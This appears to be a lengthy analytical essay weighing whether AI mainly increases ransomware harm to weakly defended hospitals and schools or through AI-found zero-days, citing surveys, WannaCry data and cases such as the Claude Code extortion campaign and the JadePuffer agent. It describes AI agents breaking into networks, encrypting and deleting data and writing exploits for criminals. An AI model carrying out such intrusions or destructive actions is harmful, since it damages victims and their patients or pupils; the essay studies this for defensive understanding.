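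The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. CBS News reports in its opening sentence that 84% of surveyed victims experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. But 69% of the organisations suffered more than one successful attack within a year, so an organisation hit four times could count towards the 84% even if AI played a part in only one of those attacks. The share of attacks involving AI could therefore be much lower than 84%.

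Semperis (2026) reports that 87% of attacks targeted identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. The company describes itself as an "identity-driven cyber resilience and crisis response company", so it has a commercial interest in the threats it reports, though this doesn't make its findings false. It also found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 59% in 2026, which fits poorly with the idea that AI has made ransomware much more profitable.

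Other surveys ask whether AI made attacks more effective, which is even harder to know. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that it had, but to confirm this they would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, more accurately reported the result as what victims say. A survey of about 100 security leaders for Halcyon is useful evidence of how worried they are. In it, 78% thought AI had made ransomware more effective and only 6% thought it had improved their own defences.

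The security company CrowdStrike counts attacks, and it found that AI-enabled ones had nearly doubled in a year, Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. The count depends on what qualifies as "AI-enabled" and on how well analysts recognise it, and both can change within a year. The number of these attacks may also still be small if it was small to begin with.

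Case files from firms that investigate attacks would be a better basis for an estimate. S-RM, one such firm, handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Investigators could record any evidence of AI use they found in each case, such as prompts left on a server, and count those cases separately from ones where someone only suspected AI use. The count would miss attackers who used AI and left no trace, but it would provide a minimum.

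### Whether the least skilled gain most

The survey figures don't separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, so the answer depends mainly on the forums and the banned accounts. The forum study is evidence against the claim for the years up to late 2025, because among the people it covers, those who could already program gained more from AI than beginners did, and something other than AI suited beginners better.

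Anthropic's data support the claim more strongly but do not establish it. They suggest that unskilled users now attempt nearly as wide a range of techniques as skilled ones. But the company observed these people only when they were using AI, so it cannot measure how much AI helped them. Suppose, using invented starting numbers, that a beginner with bought tools could have managed 5 techniques and an expert 18. With AI they use 16 and 20, so the beginner gains 11 and the expert 2. If the beginner could already have managed 15 with bought tools, the beginner gains only 1 and the expert still gains 2. The data from banned accounts do not show which starting numbers are closer to the truth.

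Together, the two records make it unlikely that the least skilled criminals gained the most from the chatbots of 2023 to 2025. They do not show whether this changed once agents could carry out attacks and not only explain them. The forum sample ends in December 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2026, a month before Sperisen and colleagues tested their agent. Repeating the forum study on posts from late 2026 would be a good test, because beginners who had found something better than ready-made scripts would probably recommend it to each other. It would still not show whether they were using it against hospitals and schools, since neither record identifies the kinds of victim attacked.

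## Three intrusions in which AI did much of the work

Published investigations of single intrusions, unlike forum posts and banned accounts, usually describe the victim and the damage as well as the attacker. AI did much of the hands-on work in three such intrusions: an extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, an attack on a database server in June 2026, and a ransomware attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. Investigators tend to publish the cases they find most striking, so these three can't show how common such attacks are.

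### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, but also a defence contractor and a financial institution. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000.

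The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems around the world, and the criminal went after organisations where it found a way in. The criminal doesn't seem to have set out to attack hospitals or churches. This fits the idea that extra attacks fall on weakly defended institutions, since such a scan finds systems that have been left exposed. But Anthropic gives little detail about the victims' security, and one victim was a defence contractor, which people wouldn't usually think of as poorly defended.

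Claude helped at every stage. It looked for ways in, gave support during live intrusions and wrote malware. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures. The work on stolen data may have been the most valuable part. *Beyond the Hype*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that ransomware groups have historically struggled to exploit what they steal because they take entire databases at once. A model can read far more of a database than most gangs would have the patience to read themselves.

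The operator, who gave the agent a written guide to preferred methods and a checklist for each new network, was probably not a beginner. Anthropic stresses that the guide only expressed preferences and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, but a beginner would be unlikely to have preferred methods, unless the guide came from someone else. Anthropic does write in its summary that people with few technical skills now carry out complex operations, but its example is developing ransomware, which this operator did not use. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a sophisticated actor would once have needed "maybe a team of sophisticated actors" for such a campaign. He was comparing one skilled person with several, not with a beginner.

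AI mainly increased the number of attempts the criminal made. Without it, the criminal could probably have broken into some of these organisations, but not one every two days while also reading the stolen files and writing the demands. If the criminal could have managed three victims alone, AI accounts for the other 14. If the criminal would otherwise have recruited partners, AI accounts for fewer, though partners take a share of the money and may talk to the police.

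The AI's role is in little doubt, because Anthropic could examine how the criminal had used its product. The effect on the victims is less clear, because Anthropic described the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected and did not report whether any of them paid. If all 17 received demands of between $75,000 and $500,000, the demands would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, well below the $22 million that UnitedHealth paid after the attack on Change Healthcare.

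The criminal also stole data without encrypting the victims' systems, so there is no sign that any hospital had to turn patients away. The estimate of about one extra Medicare death per hospital attack is for ransomware, so it doesn't apply to this campaign.

### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) uses that name for the operator behind the agent, although news reports often used it for the AI.

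The agent got in through a server that ran software for building AI applications. According to HIPAA Journal, a fix for the flaw the agent used had been available since 1 April 2025, almost 15 months before the attack, but nobody had installed it. The main target was a separate server that held an organisation's working databases. It was also exposed to the internet, and some of its weaknesses had been public for about five years.

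The victim was therefore weakly defended, but it is not known to have been a hospital or school. Sysdig did not name it, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The databases that the agent chose to delete have names referring to customers, invitations and points, which sounds more like a shop or an app. The entry server may have been a decoy for observing intruders, with no real owner to harm. Clark mentions text "planted" there, and it was still open to attack weeks later, though Clark doesn't call it a decoy.

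The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. It searched for passwords, took over the target server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

Clark's evidence that a model was running the intrusion is strong. The code was full of comments explaining the reason for each action, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When a login failed, a fix for the specific cause followed 31 seconds later. The agent also responded to ordinary prose on the server in a way that made sense only if something had understood it. A person could still have been watching and occasionally giving instructions, and Sysdig could not see how the operator had set up the agent.

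A person did part of the work. Clark told CyberScoop that someone had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also entered the main target with an administrator's password that it had not found during the intrusion. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. If so, the agent started with one of the most valuable things an intruder can have, and criminals already buy and sell such passwords.

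*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) gives the security firm Expel's reply. Its analyst Aaron Walton objects that a human operator still directed the model. The operator "appears unskilled", Walton argues, because they let the agent encrypt data without making sure anyone kept the key, and gave no Bitcoin address of their own for the ransom.

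Sysdig found a Bitcoin address in the ransom note, but it is identical to an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger. The address also works and has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, so the operator might own it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

Clark argues that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. Even without AI, though, a beginner with a ready-made tool and that administrator's password might have wiped the server. None of the individual techniques was new, and high-volume campaigns against exposed databases had already reached thousands of victims. But a fixed tool would probably have stopped at the first unexpected error, whereas the agent found the cause and carried on. AI therefore seems to have made this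 operator meaningfully more capable. It added less harm if another criminal would soon have found the server anyway, which is quite possible given the server's old and well-known faults.

### The attack on British schools

The attacker in the third case was an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware rental service that researchers first saw in February 2023. From 10 to 19 September 2026, the affiliate was inside the computer systems of a British "school estate", a group of schools with related systems. The security company Bitdefender investigated and published its findings in November in Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*.

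The affiliate reached 50 machines, encrypted 37 of them and copied 40 financial files, according to Coker's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026). The affiliate also linked three separate networks so it could move from one school to others. Coker mentions no ransom payment or lost teaching, so the harm to pupils is unclear.

Bitdefender could not establish how the affiliate first got in, which makes the schools' defences hard to judge. But the affiliate operated from a machine that the schools' security system did not manage. Bitdefender's advice to others includes putting security software on every machine and keeping administrator accounts separate between networks, which suggests that these schools were weak in both areas.

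The AI's involvement is inferred from timing and errors. On 13 September the attacker tried a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, made one small change 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it completely after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Across nine retries, each attempt followed the last by 40 to 101 seconds, however much had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

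The mistakes also suggest that the attacker used AI. The attacker tried to contact the schools' backup software in a way that did not match the software's documentation, as a model might when it writes from memory. There were also numbered revisions of the same script, and output that carried its own labels.

The evidence is weaker than it is for JadePuffer. An experienced affiliate might keep several versions of a command ready and paste in the next one within a minute, so the quick rewrite proves little on its own. The error with the backup software is harder to explain that way, although people make such errors too. Use of a model seems the best explanation for all the evidence together. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own computer, so it does not know which model was involved or where it ran. A person may even have been copying text back and forth between a chatbot and the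 network. Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, refers to signs of "possible" AI use, which is more accurate than "AI-assisted" in the headline.

The schools would probably have suffered much the same harm without AI. Apart from the ransomware, the affiliate relied on ordinary Windows functions and a few public tools, and Baciu found nothing new among them. Coker quotes the researchers as saying that the attack needed no "skill or spend that these attackers did not already have".

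AI did save the affiliate some work. The nine retries took between 6 and 15 minutes in total. If a person had needed ten minutes for each, the model saved less than an hour and a half in an intrusion that lasted more than a week. It probably also helped elsewhere, especially with linking the networks, which is repetitive work where one wrong detail stops everything. Bitdefender thinks this division of labour makes economic sense for criminals and expects more such attacks in 2027. If Bitdefender is right, the extra harm from AI falls mostly on the schools the affiliate now has time to attack next.

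### Whether clumsy attackers destroy more

Unskilled attackers are arguably more dangerous than professionals in one respect. A beginner who relies on AI may encrypt data in a way that nobody can reverse, whereas a professional ransomware gang has a reason to make decryption work, because victims will stop paying if it doesn't.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division who now works for the security company Halcyon, described one such case at a conference in 2026. The attackers had used AI for the separate parts of a ransomware attack but joined them badly, and they included no way to decrypt the files (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Kaiser expects AI to help amateurs much more than sophisticated criminals in the near future. She thinks the amateurs' attacks will be easy to block individually but numerous enough to overwhelm defenders.

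Halcyon found a similar fault in Sicarii, a ransomware rental service that began advertising for affiliates in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly, a coding error prevents anyone, including the criminals, from decrypting the victim's systems, and Kaiser advised victims not to pay. An error in a rental service can do more damage than one in a private tool because it affects every affiliate who uses the software. But programmers also make such errors without AI.

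JadePuffer's agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the encrypted records even by paying. The agent also deleted databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had. If there was no copy, even a working key would not have restored the deleted databases.

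A rough calculation helps to show how much lost keys might matter. They make things worse only for victims who would have paid, and in Semperis' survey 59% of ransomware victims paid in 2026. Suppose that all of them would have got their data back, and that losing the key doubles their losses:

average damage with lost keys = 0.59 × 2 + 0.41 × 1 = 1.59 times the usual damage

On these assumptions, a clumsy attacker does more harm per attempt than a professional only if they succeed more than 63% as often (1 ÷ 1.59). That seems unlikely at a bank, given Kaiser's view that crude attacks are easy to block. It is more plausible at a school where nobody watches the network, so the argument is strongest for the institutions the claim is about. The doubling is a guess, though, and a victim with no backups could lose far more.

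Even with a working decryption key, a hospital might not recover its files until after the most dangerous days for patients, because negotiating a ransom and decrypting the files take time. The clearest evidence of extra deaths concerns people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Not having a key would matter more during the long recovery afterwards, when staff need old scans and records.

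Beginners can also correct their mistakes. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same operator, recognisable from the contact address, returned with purpose-built ransomware less than three weeks after the first report. This version handled the keys so that the operator should be able to decrypt a victim's files after payment. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* explains that it was designed to attack trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild.

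The operator had become both more competent and more dangerous, which is some evidence against the idea that clumsiness is the main problem. The improvement also makes Walton's judgement that the operator was unskilled less certain, although AI may have written the new software too. The operator returned to the same entry server, so if that server was a decoy, the second attack may have harmed nobody.

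Neither Kaiser nor Clark compares how often skilled and unskilled attackers permanently destroy data. Security researchers are also more likely to talk about a spectacular blunder than about ransomware that worked as intended. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss amateurs, but a few examples aren't enough to show that amateurs do more damage on average.

### How the cases fit the claim

| | Extortion campaign, 2025 | JadePuffer, 2026 | School attack, 2026 |
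|---|---|---|---|
| Was the attacker unskilled? | Probably not | Probably, at least at first | Probably not |
| Were hospitals, schools or similar bodies among the victims? | Yes, with other organisations | Not known | Yes |
| How do investigators know about the AI? | From the developer's own investigation | From the agent's code and speed | From timing and errors |
| Would the same harm have happened without AI? | Some of it | Possibly | Probably most of it |

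No single case meets every condition of the claim. The operator who looked least skilled attacked a server of unknown ownership. An affiliate of an established group attacked the schools, and seems to have needed AI very little. The extortion campaign was the only case in which one person attacked many institutions, and that person apparently knew how to hack. The cases don't support the rival view either, since none of the attackers is known to have used a zero-day.

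Other recent cases mostly involve established groups. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how an agent did research, built tools and kept notes between sessions, while a person set the targets and approved sensitive actions. Most of the attempts failed, and a scan of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses produced no confirmed break-in. The agent let the affiliate reach a very wide range of targets, but the attacks succeeded only where victims were already exposed, through leaked passwords or one unpatched flaw. CloudSEK had previously caught an affiliate of another group, Gentlemen, working through an AI assistant.

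IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes malware, probably written by AI, that an extortion group used in early 2026. Lawfare reports an AI-driven password-collecting campaign that investigators have linked to two more ransomware groups, INC and Lynx. These cases are consistent with RUSI's expectation that, in the near term, AI will add to existing ransomware operations more than it transforms them. They also fit the possibility that the harm will fall on weak institutions but beginners won't be the ones causing it. However, investigators watch established groups most closely, and a beginner's failed first attempt is seldom worth publishing.

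As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that AI helped anyone shut down a hospital's computers. The extortion campaign hit health care providers, but only to steal their data. *AI agents are changing ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations*, a Journal of AHIMA article for people who manage medical records, advises hospitals to prepare for faster attacks by automating some of their defences and sharing information with one another.

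The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Bitdefender recognised the AI in the school attack only because it had records of the attacker's commands timed to the second. A small hospital with little monitoring would rarely have such records, and Anthropic can detect only the misuse of its own models. Investigators are therefore least likely to identify AI-assisted attacks on the most poorly defended institutions.

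## Advanced exploits that reach weakly defended institutions

The rival view could be right even if zero-day attacks are rare, because a single one could do more harm than hundreds of ordinary intrusions. Much of that harm may fall on hospitals and schools, because they tend to install fixes late.

### WannaCry in the English health service

The best evidence on how advanced exploits reach weakly defended institutions comes from WannaCry, ransomware that copied itself between Windows computers without anyone's help. The people who released it on 12 May 2017 used an exploit that a government had built (Microsoft said it came from the US National Security Agency) and that someone had leaked online the month before. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in March.

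*Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Health Service (NHS) suffered badly, though it was not a specific target. The report covers England, where 236 NHS trusts ran hospitals, ambulances and other services.

| Effect in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts locked out of their devices | 34 |
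| Other trusts reporting disruption | 46 |
| GP practices infected | 595 |
| Trusts that diverted emergency patients | 5 |
| Appointments cancelled (estimate) | 19,494 |
| Urgent cancer referrals cancelled | At least 139 |

NHS England counted 6,912 cancellations and raised the figure to account for follow-up appointments. Nobody counted cancelled visits to GPs. Some of the 46 uninfected trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late.

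Every infected organisation either had not installed the fix or ran a version of Windows too old to receive it. Most of the infected machines could have received the fix. NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, had sent alerts about it in March and April but had no power to make trusts act on them. Scanners and other medical equipment were harder to protect, and their makers often gave poor support.

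It is less clear that the weakest trusts suffered most. About two thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust, perhaps because a large network gave WannaCry more room to spread. Most of the infected trusts were also in two regions that WannaCry probably reached early in the day, before a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped it locking more machines. None of the 88 trusts that NHS Digital had inspected before the attack had passed its security assessment. Because weak defences were so common, size and luck probably had a large effect on which trusts lost the use of their computers.

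### Compared with ordinary ransomware

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared infected trusts with uninfected ones. Admissions at the infected trusts fell by about 6% during the week of the attack, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The health department estimated the cost at about £92 million, most of it for restoring data and systems. This estimate also covered GPs and other services outside hospitals, but it was based partly on an assumption that WannaCry disrupted 1% of all NHS care.

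Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, but their study could not rule out a rise of about a third. Trusts normally averaged 0.3 such deaths a day, and the 95% interval for the effect of infection ran from −0.1 to +0.1. Neprash and colleagues found a rise of roughly a third among patients already admitted to American hospitals. Ghafur and colleagues did not count deaths on the wards, where those patients were.

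But WannaCry was probably milder for each hospital than a typical ransomware attack. The American hospitals lost 17 to 24% of their Medicare patients in the first week, while admissions in England fell by 6%. In October 2016, an ordinary ransomware attack led one English trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry led to only seven times as many cancellations across the whole country. The health department estimated that WannaCry cost £92 million, about twelve times the cost of the attack on Sky Lakes, a single hospital in Oregon.

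So WannaCry did about as much harm to the NHS as seven to twelve separate attacks. American hospitals had about twelve recorded attacks a year between 2016 and 2021, or about two a year for a population the size of England's. By this crude comparison of two very different health systems, WannaCry did as much harm as three to six years of ordinary ransomware. If an attack like it happens once a decade, ordinary ransomware does more total harm to hospitals.

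That result depends heavily on the kill switch. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that if WannaCry had infected every trust, the lost activity would have been worth £35 million, about six times the actual figure. An attack on that scale would outweigh a decade of ordinary ones. The comparison also covers only the NHS. Worldwide, WannaCry caused losses of more than $4 billion, as much as 400 attacks like the one on Sky Lakes.

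### The first zero-day that criminals built with AI

AI could make mass attacks more frequent by finding flaws that once only governments or expert teams could find. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It got around two-factor login in a popular program for managing computer systems. Prominent criminals were working together to use it against many organisations at once.

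Google told the program's makers, who issued a fix. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors in setting it up probably also interfered. There are no known victims, so the case does not yet add to the measured harm from AI.

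Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, which models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss.

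The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals can buy those cheaply, and two-factor login is then the main protection. Most British schools use it, but the portal at Change Healthcare lacked it. An exploit like this one would expose careful and careless organisations that ran the program about equally.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google group, told SiliconANGLE that for every AI-built zero-day researchers trace, there are probably many more. Nobody has counted them, but he may well be right, because criminals who know that investigators look for explanatory comments in code have no reason to leave them there. In September, the same group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

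### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A month before Google's report, Anthropic had shown that a leading model could go much further. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

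Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Project Glasswing instead gave access to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws first, so that criminals who later got a similar model would have fewer left to use.

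Finding the flaws proved easier than confirming and fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* calls these "candidates" and reports that people had so far confirmed 1,094 of them as high or critical, and that only 97 had a fix.

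In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. His criticism of the secrecy is fair, since outsiders can't check most of the findings. Whether Mythos was the best matters less for the rival view, because if other models were already as good at finding flaws, criminals would have had the same ability sooner.

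In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Some were in health care, power and water, and many supplied software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also acknowledged that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no one else who did.

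### Hospitals' access to AI for defence

The original partners included no hospitals, and hospital executives complained. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida argued that AI companies should involve hospitals and medical software makers. Even hospitals that can afford advanced security tools are slow to buy them because of their purchasing rules.

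The June extension addressed part of this complaint. In October, Anthropic opened a programme that security teams can apply to. It has three levels of access and includes a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, but a small hospital without a security team cannot apply.

Direct access to the model might not help such a hospital much. A hospital that finds a flaw in its records system usually can't fix it, because the supplier owns the code. Giving the model to the supplier does more good, since one fix can protect every customer. But customers still have to install the fix, and some old hospital systems will never get one.

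Project Glasswing could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak organisations for a while. Each flaw a supplier fixes gives hospitals another update to test and install. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland told Becker's that software changes might soon come nightly, and Jefferson Health in Philadelphia was planning to install urgent fixes on the day they arrive. Both are large hospital systems, whereas Microsoft's assessors found that fewer than half of the rural hospitals they visited were adequately finding and fixing known flaws even before this increase in updates.

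In October 2026, South Carolina, the White House and several technology companies began a six-month pilot that gives the state's rural hospitals free security support (Muoio, 2026, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*). The organisers will also judge which tools might suit hospitals nationwide. Geller (2026) counts small and rural health care organisations among the most vulnerable parts of the country's critical infrastructure in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*.

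### The delay between a fix and its installation

A published fix protects users who install it, but it can also help attackers, because an expert can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that the maker has fixed but many users have not yet patched.

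Attackers used to take long enough to exploit a flaw that defenders had some time to respond. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much faster AI could turn software fixes into working exploits. Given 18 fixes for the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows fixes, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines.

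These results don't show that a beginner could have launched another WannaCry in June 2026. The Windows exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, and an attacker would still have had to find victims and avoid detection. Criminals did not have Mythos Preview. The best publicly available model in the tests, with its safeguards off, managed two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones. Xiao and colleagues write that the work now needs no specialised expertise, but they are experts themselves and did not test non-experts.

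Faster exploits affect some organisations more than others. An organisation is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day it installs the fix. The table compares an exploit that takes 30 days to build with one that takes a day. The installation time in the second row, 43 days, is the median Verizon found for the most dangerous known flaws. The other installation times are invented.

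| Time taken to install the fix | Days exposed, 30-day exploit | Days exposed, 1-day exploit | Added days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 43 days | 13 | 42 | 29 |
| 120 days | 90 | 119 | 29 |
| 2 years | 700 | 729 | 29 |

Speed alone barely lengthens the slowest organisation's exposure, which was already almost two years, but it more than triples the typical organisation's exposure. On this measure, AI does the most additional damage to organisations that are about average at installing fixes.

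But AI also lets attackers exploit more flaws. Many fixes never led to an attack because the few people able to build one were working on other things, which protected slow organisations without their knowing it. Suppose AI doubles the number of exploited flaws from 10 to 20 a year, and each day that a flaw is left open counts as one flaw-day. The two-year organisation goes from 7,000 flaw-days to 14,580, and the seven-day organisation from none to 120. The slowest organisations then have by far the largest increase. Xiao and colleagues expect both the speed and the number of exploits to grow, and they single out medical devices as likely to become more exposed.

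### Weaknesses in cryptography

Replacing the cryptography that protects data is like installing a fix, but usually slower, because a hospital may have to wait for each of its suppliers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the statement came at the end of a week in which conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

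The December statement's wording is more worrying than that of an announcement in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, and stated that neither affected any system in use. The December statement does not include that assurance. Both companies also plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, which suggests they take the problem seriously. They are keeping the methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone is to a usable attack.

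If someone did build one, almost every organisation would be exposed at first, and hospitals would probably stay exposed for longest. In *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), written before the December statement, the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR) warned that the change would take a long time but the sector could easily put it off. It also lists prompt patching and two-factor login among the basic measures that reduce risk most, and many hospitals have yet to manage those.

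### Whether criminals need new flaws

A common reply is that criminals rarely need anything new, because old flaws and stolen passwords still work. Much evidence supports this. JadePuffer's agent got in through a flaw for which a fix had been available for almost 15 months. The intruders at PowerSchool and Change Healthcare logged in with stolen passwords. Two years after WannaCry, about 2,300 NHS computers still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, according to *Ransomware*, a study of attacks on Windows networks.

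Even attackers with advanced AI seem to use old flaws. In November 2026, Google reported that an AI system had built and launched exploits in real attacks with no human involvement, but the flaws already had fixes (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI across their operations.

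In Verizon's figures, only 20% of health care breaches and 34% of education breaches began with a software flaw of any age. If AI doubled the number of those breaches and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 20% in health care and 34% in education, which would be a serious increase. About half of education breaches would then begin with a software flaw, but two thirds of health care breaches would still begin in some other way. Scott Dresen, the security chief of Corewell Health in Michigan, said in the Becker's article that models like Mythos would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack and make sophisticated attacks easier, without creating entirely new risks.

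The reply is weaker as a forecast. Counting breaches gives a stolen mailbox the same weight as an attack that leaves a hospital without computers, and a typical year has no attack on the scale of WannaCry. New flaws also become old ones, so if AI finds thousands more and hospitals don't install the fixes, criminals will have more old flaws to exploit in 2028. A mass attack with a zero-day can already reach educational institutions through their suppliers, as the 2025 attack on users of Oracle's software did.

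### Whether the two views are alternatives

The same event can involve both an advanced exploit and a weak institution, since the first term describes the attack and the second describes the victim. WannaCry spread using a government's exploit, and it damaged the NHS because updates had not been installed. It therefore supports the claim about poorly defended institutions if harm is counted by victim, but the rival view if harm is counted by method. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an open letter from more than 100 companies that treats the two as one danger, in which AI makes sophisticated attacks cheap and hospitals and water plants then face large numbers of them.

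The two views disagree about which kind of AI help adds the most harm, and therefore about how to prevent it. Installing Microsoft's fix would have prevented WannaCry, while stopping chatbots from coaching beginners would not have. But installing fixes promptly would also stop many beginners, since they mostly rely on known flaws, so the choice between the two views often makes little practical difference to a hospital.

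A hospital can't patch a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. Only the people who write the software, or who control the AI models that find its flaws, can do much about zero-days in advance. So far, there is much stronger evidence that AI can find zero-days than that criminals have hurt anyone with the ones it found.

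## Models of how AI changes who is attacked

Past attacks are weak evidence of which victims criminals will choose once AI makes attacks cheap. Researchers have studied the question with simple economic arguments about profit and with risk models that estimate the harm from whole categories of attack.

### When a small victim becomes worth attacking

Criminals who attack for money have usually had to choose between two strategies. They can put a great deal of work into one rich victim, such as a bank, or use one cheap method on millions of poor ones. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, call these strategies depth and breadth, and argue that AI could let an attacker have both. They value an attack as follows:

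value = p × n − C

An attack makes money only if p × n is greater than C, where p is the profit from each victim, n is the number of victims, and C is the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it.

This explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. Finding a way into a program with 10,000 users takes less work than finding one into a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore gain more for their work by attacking the popular program, even though its makers protect it better.

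The same reasoning applies to a small organisation that an attacker would have to deal with individually. Suppose, with invented sums, that an attack on one school would bring in $5,000 but require skilled work costing $8,000. The attacker would lose $3,000, so a sensible criminal leaves the school alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes $4,000, even though the school is no richer and no worse defended.

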